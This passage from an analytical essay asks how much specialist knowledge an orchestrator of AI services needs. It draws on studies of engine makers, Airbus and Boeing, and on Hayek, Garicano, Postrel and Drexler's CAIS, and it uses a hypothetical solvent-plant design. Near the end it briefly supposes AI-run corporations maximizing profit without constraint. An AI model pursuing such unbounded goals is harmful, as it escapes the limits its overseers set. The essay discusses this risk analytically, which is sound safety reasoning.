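| Company A | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| Company B | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| Company C | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.08 |

Company C's scores fit this account well. They fell in gearboxes and rose a lot in controls, which the company was studying but mostly buying. Company A's scores don't fit, because its gearbox score rose in the decade when it was supposedly losing the ability to integrate gearboxes. The account of what happened at Company A therefore relies on interviews and on the failures themselves.

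### Two ways to defeat an interface

Brusoni and colleagues argue that a firm needs this extra knowledge when the technologies in its product advance at uneven rates, or when the parts interact in ways that nobody can predict. Both conditions cause trouble for a fixed interface, which is an agreed description of what passes between two parts.

An interface reflects what its designers thought each part could do when they wrote it. If one technology then improves much faster than the others, the interface goes out of date even though every part still meets its specification. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, use the laptop as an example. Processors had improved so much faster than batteries that a laptop had enough computing power for a space mission but barely lasted a flight across the Atlantic. A processor supplier could have met every requirement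 and made this mismatch worse. Someone had to know a little about both processors and batteries to see that the laptop needed a slower chip and a longer battery life. Similarly, a specification for hydromechanical controls would not have included the new functions that digital electronics made possible, so a firm that knew only the specification had no reason to ask for them.

Unpredictable interactions are a more basic problem, because an interface can only cover what its designers thought of. The gearbox technology hadn't changed much, but the engine was bigger, and no specification covered the effects of its size.

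A good request form can cover the corrosion in the solvent plant, so it is not a problem of this kind. The engine evidence supports a broad orchestrator mainly for plants of an unfamiliar type or size, where the form's designers could not have known what to ask.

When a product fails because of an interaction that even an expert couldn't have predicted, an integrator's knowledge can still help it work out why the product failed and which part to change. Prencipe thinks Company B's internal supplier gave the company the ability to solve such problems. An integrator without that knowledge might find the same faults by testing the whole product thoroughly, but it would then depend on its suppliers to explain them, and each supplier knows only its own part.

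### Patents and car makers

Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe (2007), in *Exploring the Miracle*, used patents to trace the knowledge behind airframes and aircraft instruments. They describe an industry in which specialists provide deep knowledge and the lead manufacturer provides broad knowledge, and conclude that integrators must have the broadest knowledge bases.

The most recent evidence, also about engines, comes from Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025). In *Cross-border innovation for global value chain orchestration*, they used about 280,000 patents to compare five lead engine makers with their suppliers and other partners from 2002 to 2014. They measured a firm's breadth by the number of technology classes its patents covered, and found that the lead firms were broader. They also report that the gap widened as engines became more complex, although their regression equation has no term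 for a change in the gap. Over the same years, the number of partnerships in their data grew from 15 to 135, and firms did more of their research jointly. Relying more on partners evidently did not narrow the engine makers' own knowledge.

Counting patent classes is a crude way to measure what an integrator needs. Rolls-Royce, one of the five, also has marine and nuclear businesses, and its patents in those fields may be unrelated to integrating engines. Large firms with many patents also tend to cover more classes. The regression controls for firm size and research spending, but the simpler comparison of averages does not. The study shows that lead firms are broad, but it doesn't test whether the broader ones build better engines. Turkina and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold in other industries.

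Research on cars comes closer to testing whether the knowledge helps. Prencipe reports Akira Takeishi's 2002 study of how Japanese car makers managed their suppliers. Those that were better at developing new components had kept knowledge both of the components and of how they fit together. They could outsource design and manufacture as long as they kept this knowledge. In 1996 Jeffrey Liker and colleagues found that American car makers could not easily have replicated 63 percent of the development effort, compared with 39 percent for Japanese car makers. Prencipe attributes the Japanese firms' competitive advantage in the 1990s to this kind of knowledge. That claim seems too strong, given how much else differed between the two countries' car industries.

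Turkina and colleagues also cite work by Francesco Zirpoli and Markus Becker on car makers that outsourced design. Zirpoli and Becker associate a lack of this knowledge with delays, falling quality and difficulty in scaling up, and they hold that in many industries designers can make a product only so modular. Mari Sako and Fiona Murray illustrate this limit with a car's vibration at a given speed, which depends on subtle links between its body, chassis, engine and drive-train. Four suppliers who each understand their own system could deliver four good parts that don't make a workable car together.

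### Airbus, Boeing and the flight-control computer

Airbus and Boeing are close competitors, but they made opposite choices about the computers that turn a pilot's movements into instructions for an aircraft's control surfaces. This suggests that integrators do not always need deep knowledge of critical parts. *Outsourcing of strategic resources and capabilities* (Beaugency, Sakinç and Talbot, 2015) compared the two companies using ten interviews, company documents and patents from 1980 to 2010.

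Airbus initially bought these computers from a French supplier. It began bringing their design and production in-house with the A330/340 and finished with the A380 and A350. Boeing bought the computers for its 777 from GEC Avionics but kept control over standards and compliance. It outsourced much more on the 787, letting suppliers design, build and integrate whole subsystems. In 2004 it had decided to sell a major unit that integrated electronic components and oversaw the suppliers.

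Boeing kept learning about flight controls in general, with 228 families of flight-control patents over the period to Airbus's 176. Boeing's patents increasingly concerned wings, flight indicators and links to other equipment, while Airbus's concerned the control system itself. But given how many Boeing had, its choice doesn't show that an integrator only needs to know how parts connect.

Beaugency and colleagues attribute the choice partly to Boeing putting more weight than Airbus on returns to shareholders, and therefore on cutting costs. Between 1999 and 2014, Boeing paid out five times as much cash as Airbus in dividends and share repurchases, while its capital investment fell below Airbus's as a share of revenue. They also point to the two companies' different histories with partners. Boeing had shared costs and risks with Italian and Japanese manufacturers since the 1970s, and 70 percent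 of the 787's value came from outside the company, compared with 50 percent for the A350.

If this is right, Boeing's outsourcing is little evidence of how much knowledge it needed, because Boeing outsourced for other reasons. Airbus's choice doesn't show that it needed to make the computers either, since Brusoni and colleagues don't say that an integrator has to make the parts itself. Beaugency and colleagues say that research spending on the 787 rose unexpectedly, mostly because of Boeing's own missteps, but they do not trace the rise to flight controls. In 2013 Boeing reorganized its research and opened a centre that covered electronics and flight sciences. That looks like a partial change of mind, though Boeing may have had other reasons to reorganize.

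### Products that need no knowledgeable integrator

Many assemblers manage with far less knowledge. Brusoni and Prencipe say that a firm can put together a personal computer or a trolley by mixing and matching parts bought on the market, because the parts connect through standard interfaces. They use the two conditions to distinguish these products from engines and cars.

| | Predictable interactions | Unpredictable interactions |
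|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | Assembler buys standard parts (personal computers, trolleys) | Integrator with broad knowledge leads its suppliers (cars) |
| **Technology changes quickly** | Integrator with broad knowledge leads specialists (drugs) | One firm does most of the work (mobile phone systems) |

The bottom right corner, where both conditions hold, weakens the case for splitting up capabilities. There, even a knowledgeable integrator may do worse than a single firm that makes nearly everything itself, which resembles Ngo's expectation that a unified agent will outcompete a collection of services. But Brusoni and Prencipe give only one example of this, and they call complete integration an extreme case.

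The personal computer doesn't fit well in the top left corner. Processors change very quickly, and the paper itself uses the laptop as an example of uneven progress. Fast change inside a part probably does little harm if the interface hides it from the rest of the machine. In that case, how predictably the parts interact matters more than how fast they change, and speed matters mostly because it makes surprises more likely.

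Even a firm whose product is modular may need to know more than it makes. Brusoni and Prencipe's *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity* (2001) covers aircraft engines and chemical plants. Both are modular, but in both cases they found that one firm still had to coordinate the others and know about more fields than it worked in. Paoli and Prencipe's *The Role of Knowledge Bases in Complex Product Systems* (1999) similarly argues that the "virtual corporation", which buys most of what it needs on the market, may not work for products like aircraft engines. They think people's knowledge depends too much on where they acquired it for managers to divide it cleanly.

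A product can also move from one corner to another. Hard-disk makers bought parts from suppliers while the interfaces between them were stable. Then the magneto-resistive head, a new kind of read head, made the parts interdependent again. Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki found that Fujitsu coped best because it had kept researching whole systems, materials and components while buying from suppliers. This research may have looked like a waste of money for years. A new type of service could cause the same kind of change for an orchestrator that works well with today's request forms.

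### How much of this applies to an orchestrator

The integrators in these studies knew a lot about each supplier's field, but less than the supplier did. Prencipe (2000) says engine makers need a deep understanding of how components work inside to specify and test them. Yet Company C never tried to acquire everything needed to design, manufacture and assemble a complete control system. If orchestrators are similar, one that works across forty fields would need more than slight knowledge of them for difficult integration work, but would not need to be an expert in all forty.

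Their breadth also had limits. An engine maker knows about metals, combustion and electronics because engines contain them, but it has no use for pharmacology. This supports having several orchestrators, each broad within one kind of product, much more than it supports the claim that an orchestrator must understand every field AI services cover.

Engine makers are also organizations with thousands of employees. At Company C, different teams worked out the requirements for different levels of the control system. Patents belong to the firm, so they can't be used to determine whether any one engineer understood both gearboxes and software. The evidence from engines therefore doesn't rule out dividing an orchestrator's work among several narrower services.

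Some of the reasons integrators know a lot have no clear counterpart in software. Brusoni and Prencipe argue that suppliers accept an integrator's authority because the integrator can solve problems they can't. Integrators that cut too many staff lost this authority because suppliers stopped assuming they were competent. Developers can build an AI service to answer an orchestrator's requests, so the orchestrator's authority doesn't have to depend on its competence. But the orchestrator would still have to define the problem well, and the integrators that cut too many staff had lost that ability too.

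Costs also differ, so the comparison with engine makers may understate how broad orchestrators will become. Engine makers pay for every expert they keep, which gives them a reason to keep as few as they can, yet they still maintain knowledge well beyond what they make. A developer who uses a large general model as an orchestrator gets broad knowledge without paying for each field separately. Developers may therefore give orchestrators more breadth than the work requires, just because narrowing them would take extra effort.

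## The economic case for coordinators that know little of the specialties

Most buyers know far less about their suppliers than engine makers know about theirs. A café owner can use an espresso machine without understanding its valves, and a hospital can buy electricity without employing anyone who could run a power station. Economists have explained this by pointing to substitutes for the missing knowledge, such as a price, a set of directions or a colleague to ask. If one of these works for AI services, an orchestrator could use specialists in forty fields while knowing little about any of them. But each substitute still depends on someone having some knowledge, and sometimes the coordinator must have it.

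### Prices

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central authority could never collect the knowledge it needed to plan an economy. Much of that knowledge is practical rather than scientific, such as what a shipper knows about half-empty steamers or a manager knows about an idle machine, and it soon goes out of date. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot. But those people know little about the rest of the economy, where almost anything that happens could affect what they should do.

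Prices solve much of this problem. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin then start to economize on it, without needing to know which event happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the mine. Hayek called this an "economy of knowledge" and compared producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He thought that even a planner who knew everything would need something like prices, because otherwise every small change would mean reworking the whole plan.

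Hayek's argument goes further than a case for an orchestrator with little specialist knowledge, since a market has no orchestrator at all. He says a market works because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap" for information to pass from one to the next. Cohen and Levinthal recommend much the same overlap within a firm, where colleagues share enough knowledge to communicate but nobody knows everything.

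Users of tin still have to understand their own business. When the price of tin rises, a canning company has a reason to use less of it, but has to know whether a thinner coating would still protect the food. Similarly, if nickel became more expensive, the finance service for the solvent plant would report a lower return. The orchestrator would learn from the price change that the design had become worse, but not that a cleaner product stream would allow a cheaper metal.

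Prices also work well for tin because one tonne of it is much like another, whereas services differ more. If one chemistry service charges $40 for a reaction route and another charges $60, the higher price may reflect more careful reporting of impurities, or the service may just be better known. Hayek made a similar objection to planning from statistics, which requires planners to lump together things that differ in location and quality, even when the differences matter to the decision. An average price for "reaction routes" would have the same problem.

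Sellers can make goods easier to compare by sorting them into grades, but somebody has to define the grades. Virginia Postrel (1995), in *Knowledge at a Cost*, describes a steel company whose marketing department wanted to classify products by how customers used them, while manufacturing wanted to classify them by how they were made. She also describes a health insurer that kept a five-person unit to settle disputes over how to code medical procedures. Doctors, customers and the insurer's own departments all wanted different categories, and no single set was the correct one. People can use such a system with little knowledge of medicine, but those who maintain it need to know a fair amount about what everyone else is trying to do.

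Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, but added that this only moves the problem to choosing the experts. He left that problem open, and it matters a great deal for orchestrators. His argument about prices concerns a different kind of knowledge, that of local and temporary circumstances. An orchestrator can use prices to learn that a service has become scarce, but they are not much help in judging whether the service is any good.

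### Directions and finished products

Harold Demsetz offered a different account in *The Theory of the Firm Revisited* (1988). He started from the fact that learning something usually takes much more effort than using it, so people who know a subject can save others the trouble of learning it by giving them directions. A chemist can write a procedure for a technician who has never studied chemistry. Experts can also build their knowledge into a product, as a drug company does when it sells tablets with a leaflet instead of teaching its customers pharmacology. Demsetz used this to explain the boundaries between firms. A firm tends to keep working on a product until the buyer can use it without knowing how to make it.

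Cohen and Levinthal treat targeted knowledge as a special case, while Demsetz argues that most of the economy works this way. Their disagreement is therefore largely about which cases are typical.

Demsetz's account of directions supports a thin orchestrator less than it first appears to. In his firm, people who know more give directions to people who know less. An orchestrator directing a chemistry service knows less chemistry than the service does, so the saving he describes isn't available. It is available when the specialists direct the orchestrator. If the mechanical engineering service attaches a note to its design saying that the reactor must not come into contact with wet hydrogen chloride, the orchestrator can follow the note without understanding corrosion. It only has to compare the substances in the note with those in the chemistry service's report. A thin orchestrator would therefore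 have to spend much of its time taking directions from its own specialists.

That works until two specialists give conflicting directions. The chemistry service might call for high pressure to get a good yield, while the engineering service calls for low pressure to keep the reactor cheap. Neither service's directions cover the trade-off. The orchestrator could ask for designs at several pressures and pick the one with the highest return. This would take little knowledge of chemistry, provided the orchestrator recognized that pressure was the variable to change.

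Directions also depend on the writer knowing what the reader will do. Virginia Postrel repeats a scientist's explanation of why laboratories struggle to copy each other's apparatus. The way someone glued a part may turn out to be critical, and the scientist writing the instructions may forget to mention that the technician always puts a copy of *Physical Review* on top of it for weight. He has no idea that this matters, and the reader wouldn't know to ask.

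Eric von Hippel, an economist of innovation, calls knowledge like this "sticky", meaning that it is hard to transfer. The user's knowledge can be sticky too. In *Economics of Product Development by Users*, von Hippel (1998) accepts that specialists get better at a type of problem by solving many examples of it, which is a reason to take problems to them. But he argues that when the details of a problem are hard to pass on, the work tends to move to the people who have those details and will benefit from the solution. If the solvent company has dozens of unwritten preferences about how its plants should run, its orchestrator may have to do some of the design itself, because explaining everything to a specialist would take longer, even if the specialist charges little.

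The buyer must also be able to tell good work from bad. Brennan (2010), in *The Division of Epistemic Labour*, observes that exchange requires people to know certain things, and that what they need to know to assess quality depends on whether they want knowledge for itself or have bought a product that embodies it. A café owner can judge an espresso machine by drinking the coffee, but the solvent company can't judge a reactor design by what it produces until it has paid for the reactor. Most of what AI services return, such as designs, forecasts and legal opinions, falls somewhere between a product like the espresso machine and bare knowledge.

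### Passing problems up

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models how a group should divide up knowledge when its members can ask each other for help.

- Each worker meets one problem a day and produces one unit of output if somebody solves it.
- Some problems are common and others are rare. Learning to solve more of them costs more.
- A worker who can't solve a problem can take it to a helper. The helper spends a fraction h of a day on each question, whether or not she knows the answer.
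- Nobody can tell by looking at a problem who is able to solve it. A worker can tell only whether she can solve it herself.

Workers should then learn the common problems, since they will use that knowledge most days, and pass the rarer ones to helpers who have learned those. A rare problem may come up too seldom for any one worker to bother learning about it, but a helper who takes questions from many workers will see it often.

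Suppose that each worker faces one problem a day and can solve 80 percent of them, and that a helper spends h = 0.1 days on each problem a worker can't solve. Each worker then passes an average of 0.2 problems a day to a helper, which takes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 days of the helper's time. One helper can therefore serve 1/0.02 = 50 workers.

If the helper can solve everything she receives, these 51 people solve 50 problems a day. Without a helper, 51 ordinary workers would solve about 41. If all 51 learned to solve every problem, they would solve 51, but 50 more of them would have to learn about the rare problems. Having a helper is better than training everyone if that learning costs each person more than about a fiftieth of what she produces.

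The group can add more layers in the same way. Suppose helpers solve three quarters of the questions they receive and pass the rest to an expert, who also spends a tenth of a day on each.

| Layer | People | Problems received per day | Problems solved per day | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200 | 200 | 160 | The common problems |
| Helpers | 4 | 40 | 30 | Less common problems |
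| Expert | 1 | 10 | 10 | The rarest problems |

When answering a question takes less of a helper's time, workers can know less. If h falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a helper can still serve 50 workers who solve only 60 percent of their problems themselves. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) extended the theory to people with different levels of skill. The less skilled learn less than they would if they worked alone, because they can ask for help, while highly skilled people can apply their knowledge through large teams.

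Some evidence suggests that the gains are large. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard studied how American lawyers organize their work and what they earn, and estimated that working in hierarchies raises their output by at least 30 percent. The estimate comes from fitting the theory to the data, so its accuracy depends on the theory's. They also report that lawyers' earnings and working arrangements are generally consistent with the theory's main predictions.

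### Where an orchestrator would fit in the hierarchy

Hierarchies are useful in this model because matching problems with the people who can solve them is hard. If a worker could see that a problem was about corrosion and knew who handled corrosion, she would go straight to that person, and the hierarchy would serve no purpose.

Now suppose there are forty specialists, only one of them can solve a given problem, and the worker has to ask them in random order. She would ask 20.5 of them on average. At a tenth of a day each, this would take about two days of the specialists' time to produce one day's output. In the hierarchy shown above, a question that leaves a worker takes an average of 1.25 consultations, or an eighth of a day. Nobody in that hierarchy needs a directory of who knows what, because every question just goes up. But this saves time only because the helpers in the middle know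 enough to answer most of the questions that reach them, whatever the subject.

An orchestrator could sit at either end of such a hierarchy. At the bottom, it would do the ordinary parts of a job itself and send the hard parts to specialists, so it would need to know the common problems of every field it dealt with, like a family doctor. At the top, it would receive the problems the specialists had failed to solve, so it would need the rarest knowledge. Garicano's managers are the most expert people in the firm on the problems that reach them, so a coordinator that knows little is more like his workers.

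The model allows for a worker who knows nothing. She would pass every problem to a helper, who could serve 10 such workers if h = 0.1, or 100 if h = 0.01. Since one AI service can send another a long message in seconds, a low value of h may be realistic for software. This is probably the theory's best argument for an orchestrator that knows very little.

Cohen and Levinthal would question whether h, the helper's time per question, stays low. In Garicano's 2000 model, the helper can be ignorant of all the problems that the workers solve for themselves, and a question takes her the same time however little she has in common with the person asking. Cohen and Levinthal argue that people with little shared background have trouble communicating. If this raised h from 0.1 to 0.4, one helper could serve only about 12 workers instead of 50. Absorptive capacity would then matter in Garicano's hierarchy,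 because it would help determine how long each question takes.

### Knowing when to ask

In Garicano's model, workers always know when they can't solve a problem. The orchestrator for the solvent plant never asked anyone about corrosion because it didn't recognize that there was anything to ask.

Suppose the 50 workers recognize only half of the 10 problems they meet each day that are beyond them. The helper gets 5 questions and is free for half the day, while the other 5 problems end in bad work that everyone believes is finished. A manager who looked only at her workload might give her another 50 workers. The group would then look more efficient than one whose workers knew their limits, because one helper would serve 100 workers instead of 50, but the number of unnoticed failures would double to 10 a day.

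Workers can also ask about problems they could have handled themselves. If they passed half their problems to the helper, the helper could serve only 20 workers. For software this is the less serious mistake, and developers could reduce the danger by making an orchestrator ask too often. But more questions won't help if the orchestrator asks the wrong ones. It could consult the chemistry service ten times about yield without learning about the steel.

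Recognizing a problem takes less knowledge than solving it. A family doctor can suspect a rare disease without being able to treat it. But recognizing a problem still takes knowledge of the field, and a general sense of what is difficult may not be enough. *A Model of the Babbage Firm* compares generalists, who fill in answers from existing knowledge and sometimes get them wrong, with specialists, who reason out new answers around a particular point. In one version of the model, the questions that should go to specialists are scattered among those that generalists should answer. If an orchestrator's questions are scattered in the same way, it can't rely on a rule such as "handle the easy ones and pass on the hard ones", and would need to know roughly where its own answers stop being reliable.

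### When specialists do well to stay ignorant of one another

The corrosion in the solvent plant is an example of what the management scholar Steven Postrel calls a glitch, in which one specialist's ignorance of another's field spoils the work. A designer might release a design that no factory could make at a profit, or a programmer might release software that fails on the users' machines. Postrel (2007), in *How Does Management Affect Capabilities?*, explains that he and David Hoopes studied glitches because they thought it would be almost impossible to trace which knowledge had made a product succeed. Designers rely on countless commonsense facts, such as that big pills are hard to swallow. The knowledge missing in a glitch is finite, and the people involved can often say exactly what it was.

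He also mentions NASA's report on the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Ground software had supplied thruster data in pound-seconds, although the specification called for newton-seconds. Because the correct form already existed and the software didn't follow it, the loss is weaker evidence than it seems for improving the form instead of broadening knowledge. The investigators listed the navigation team's unfamiliarity with the spacecraft as one of the contributing causes.

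In *Islands of Shared Knowledge* (2002), Postrel asked when it is worthwhile to prevent glitches by having specialists learn about each other's work. His model of product design distinguishes specialist capability, which is how good people are at their own job, from trans-specialist understanding, which is what they know about someone else's. He found that, contrary to some earlier work, specialist capability can substitute for trans-specialist understanding.

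A simplified version, which is not Postrel's own equation, shows why. Suppose that a factory can make a share s of the designs that a designer comes up with. Suppose also that the designer knows enough about manufacturing to notice and fix a share t of the designs that it can't make. The share of designs that succeed is then

1 − (1 − s)(1 − t)

If the factory can make half the designs (s = 0.5), a designer who catches half of the bad ones raises the success rate from 50 to 75 percent. If the factory can make 95 percent of them, the same knowledge raises it only from 95 to 97.5 percent. The company could get the same result with an entirely ignorant designer by improving the factory until it could make 97.5 percent of the designs.

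Since there are two ways to get the same result, the company should choose the cheaper one. Postrel therefore concludes that whether specialists should stay ignorant of each other's fields depends mainly on the cost of learning, not the shape of the benefits. If a designer would have to study for years before learning anything useful about manufacturing, it is better to improve the factory. If a week on the factory floor would prevent most glitches, and the factory is already so good that further improvement is expensive, the designer should spend the week there.

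This conflicts with Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 paper, which *Islands of Shared Knowledge* cites. In their model, a larger pool of outside knowledge makes a firm's own knowledge more valuable. In the simplified version of Postrel's model, better specialists make it less valuable. Both can be right, because specialists can improve by tolerating more mistakes, which could make the orchestrator's job easier, or by offering more choices, which could make it harder. If the mechanical engineering service becomes able to design a safe reactor for any product stream and checks the stream for itself, the orchestrator has less reason to know about corrosion. If the chemistry service starts offering twelve routes to the solvent instead of one, each with its own impurities and costs, the orchestrator has more use for some chemistry.

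### The black box principle

Virginia Postrel reports a rule of thumb that her husband, Steven Postrel, calls the "black box principle". People should ignore the inner workings of very capable specialties and learn only about those that have trouble meeting their requirements. She gives the example of programmers, who needed to know much less about chips in 1995 than in 1985 because they were less likely to push the hardware to its limits. An orchestrator following this rule would learn about perhaps three fields out of forty.

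The rule is sensible, but an orchestrator that follows it needs at least to know how close each service is to its limits. Programmers in 1995 could ignore chips because they had capacity to spare. Engine makers also had good reason to treat the gearbox as a black box for twenty years. Then they built much larger engines, which used up their spare capacity without their noticing, and the gearboxes failed. A service could report how close it is to its limits if its developers had tested it on similar jobs.

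Postrel uses his result to explain why the economy relies on people knowing very different things, yet studies of product development find that firms do better when their specialists know more about each other's work. In his 2007 post, he also calls it a little odd that nobody finds firms with too much of this integration. He argues that situations where people should learn across specialties, which he calls "islands of shared knowledge in a sea of mutual ignorance", are rare in the economy as a whole but common where managers do important work.

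This weakens the argument from cafés and hospitals. Most buyers know little about what they buy, but most purchases don't need a coordinator. A company that only wants a contract translated can send it directly to a translation service. People will turn to orchestrators largely for jobs whose parts affect one another, and those are the jobs most likely to be on an island. The rarity of such jobs in the whole economy is therefore weak evidence about how much an orchestrator needs to know.

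Some of a coordinator's work takes no knowledge of the specialties even there. Postrel lists other reasons why people's efforts fail to fit together: their interests may conflict, their individually reasonable choices may clash, or they may give different weights to goals they are supposed to share. If the chemistry service maximizes yield while the finance service maximizes return, the orchestrator can correct this by giving both the same objective. It can do so without knowing what hydrogen chloride does to steel, as long as it knows what the solvent company wants.

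### When knowledge is cheap to copy

These economists were all writing about people, who each have to learn everything separately. That is why it is cheaper for one helper to learn the rare problems than for all 50 workers to learn them. But developers can train a model once and copy it 50 times without paying for the training again. If cost were the only consideration, they might well give every worker the helper's knowledge and do without the helper.

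If broad knowledge requires a larger model, its owner pays more to run it on every problem, including the 80 percent that a smaller model could have solved. That gives developers a reason to build something like Garicano's hierarchy, with a cheap model in front and an expensive one behind it. The reason disappears if the larger model becomes cheap enough, or if the smaller one fails to pass on too many of the problems it should.

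The same applies to Postrel's result, which depends mainly on how much effort learning takes. A large general model already has some knowledge of every field, so the economic case for keeping an orchestrator ignorant is weaker than the case for keeping a person ignorant. Developers who want an orchestrator that knows little will more often need to justify it on safety grounds, and to accept some glitches that a broader one would have caught.

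## Drexler's case that AI services can be combined without one all-round agent

Drexler gives two separate answers to the claim that a system of services needs an all-round agent at its centre. First, he argues that coordinating specialists requires little of their knowledge, and that software could do much of the coordination by comparing descriptions of tasks with descriptions of services. Second, he argues that a system can know about almost everything and still be safe if its job is narrow enough.

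### How much a manager shares with the specialists

Drexler starts from organizations, which divide up knowledge as well as work and so achieve things that no individual could. People can study organic chemistry, finance and mechanical engineering in parallel because most of what one group learns doesn't depend on what the others learn. He expects machine learning to follow the same pattern. He thinks even a system without human limits on communication would gain little from merging the day-to-day work of these fields. It would have to reproduce the same division of labour internally, where nobody could see it.

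Drexler then says that managing across fields has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge at the centre of each. He cites no study for this and relies on the reader's experience of ordinary companies. The claim is plausible, since few plant managers could devise a chemical reaction. But small overlaps add up across many fields. Suppose a specialist knows 10,000 useful facts about a field and a manager needs only 200 of them. A manager of forty such fields needs 8,000 facts, nearly as many as a specialist, spread over everything the company does. If Drexler is right about the overlap, an orchestrator can do without deep knowledge of any field, but it may still need to know something about many of them.

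The overlap can also grow, as engine makers found when larger engines led to trouble with gearboxes. Drexler applies his claim to developing a chemical-processing system as well as operating one. Engine makers most needed to understand their suppliers' work during development, so the evidence from engines counts against his claim about development.

Drexler's best technical example is a Google translation model built as a "mixture of experts". One component acts as a manager and sends each fragment of a sentence to several small networks from a pool of thousands. These networks came to specialize in odd aspects of grammar and meaning during training, without anyone assigning their specialties. The example shows that a manager can make good use of experts without doing their work. However, this manager trained alongside its experts on the same sentences, so it got constant feedback on its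 choices. An orchestrator that calls on services built elsewhere gets much less practice. The translation manager also never has to work out what the task is, because it is always translation.

### Matching tasks to services by nearness

Drexler's most specific proposal is a way to choose services using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent something, such as a sentence, an image or a product. When the numbers are treated as coordinates, a well-trained network puts similar things near each other. It can also put two different kinds of thing in the same space. Researchers have done this with recipes and food photographs, so that a photograph of a dish is near its recipe.

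Drexler suggests doing the same with tasks and services. A task's position would reflect the kind of work, the subject, the output wanted, and constraints such as speed or how much a mistake would matter. A service's position would reflect what it does well. The software would then look for the services nearest to the task.

Neural networks usually measure nearness by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

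where

- a·b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates;
- |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and |b| is the length of b.

The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It is close to 0 for almost any two random directions in a space with many dimensions.

Real embeddings have tens to thousands of coordinates, few of which have a plain meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only three, for chemistry, mechanics and money, and that the solvent plant's services have these invented positions:

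- the chemistry service is at (9, 2, 1);
- the mechanical engineering service is at (2, 9, 2);
- the finance service is at (1, 1, 9).

A request to size a reactor for a given pressure and temperature might be at (3, 8, 1). Its dot product with the mechanical engineering service is 3×2 + 8×9 + 1×2 = 80. The two lengths are √74 ≈ 8.60 and √89 ≈ 9.43, so the similarity is 80 / (8.60 × 9.43) ≈ 0.99. The table gives the other results for this request and the results for a request to find a metal that can withstand wet hydrogen chloride.

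| Task | Chemistry | Mechanical engineering | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size a reactor (3, 8, 1) | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Find a metal for wet hydrogen chloride (6, 6, 1) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

The reactor request goes to the mechanical engineering service. The metals request falls between two services and isn't very close to either. If the software accepts only matches above 0.95, it will treat the metals request as a gap.

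Drexler compares services to tiles on a floor, with other services underneath to handle tasks that fall through the gaps. Services in the first layer down train new systems on demand. They handle a wider range of tasks than ordinary services but are slower, and the first use of a new system requires data and computing power. If an existing service, such as one for chemistry, is a near match, they can adapt it instead of starting from nothing. Below them are AI research services, which look for new designs and training methods by delegating to narrower services.

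The size of the catalogue of services is unlikely to be an obstacle. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds on a single processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But Drexler had no comparable results for matching tasks to AI services, and he suggests experiments. He also acknowledges that distance between embeddings may not capture everything that matters in choosing a service, and that another matching method may be better.

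The proposal is attractive for anyone who wants a thin coordinator, because software can detect that a task is far from every service without understanding the task. Probably no service is ready for such a task. In Garicano's model, workers always know when a problem is beyond them. The solvent plant's orchestrator lacked that ability, and measuring distance is a rough substitute for it.

### What matching leaves to someone else

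The solvent plant fails even if the matching is perfect. The orchestrator requested a reactor and reached the right service, with a similarity of 0.99. But it sent no request about metals, because it lacked the knowledge to see that one was needed. Matching can begin only after somebody has divided the job and described the parts.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, highlighted this dependence in the discussion of his 2019 summary of Drexler's report. He suggested comparing CAIS to iterated amplification, a proposal for answering hard questions by repeatedly splitting them into subquestions until a basic model can answer each one. This works only for problems that someone can split up.

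Drexler treats coordination as another service. A fully developed CAIS would include a service that coordinates the others and gives users seamless access to them, much as a well-behaved AGI agent might. Drexler complains, with some justice, that people who imagine AGI agents treat general ability as a simple component and so hide how difficult it is. The same complaint applies to his coordination service, because he assumes that developers can build it but doesn't explain how.

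Distance also misses new problems that people describe in familiar words. If an engine maker in the early 1990s had asked a matching system for a gearbox to fit its new engine, the system would have returned the usual gearbox specialist with a very high score, because the request looked like those of the previous twenty years. The request would not have mentioned the effects of the engine's size.

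Finally, matching still requires the related knowledge but moves it somewhere else. The network that places the question about metals between chemistry and mechanics needs enough knowledge of both to do so. Drexler suggests that distances in a well-trained space would predict how well a service will do a task, so somebody must first have graded a lot of work. A network that can place any task from any field needs at least slight knowledge of every field, so it would be broad even if it only turned descriptions into lists of numbers. It is therefore a better example of Drexler's second answer than of his first.

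### Broad knowledge in a bounded job

Drexler accepts that some jobs need broad, connected knowledge. A system that translates chemistry textbooks benefits from what its other parts have learned from mathematics texts, and translating a history of chemistry requires knowledge of both chemistry and history. He therefore expects the boundaries between areas of expertise inside such a system to be soft. Developers would draw them for efficiency and wouldn't try to withhold knowledge from any part.

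For these jobs, Drexler relies on the task to keep the system safe instead of keeping fields of knowledge apart, because training rewards only good translation. Developers don't need a formal definition of translation, since the examples and the scoring are enough to keep the system on task. If the same holds for an orchestrator, it can have related knowledge of every field its services cover without becoming the dangerous planner in premise 5.

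Drexler calls the range of suitable jobs an open question, though he expects it to stretch from driving a car to engineering a city's transport system. He also warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint. By that standard, an orchestrator looks fairly safe if it has to produce three plant designs by Friday, but not if the same model, with the same knowledge, is told to make the solvent company as rich as possible.

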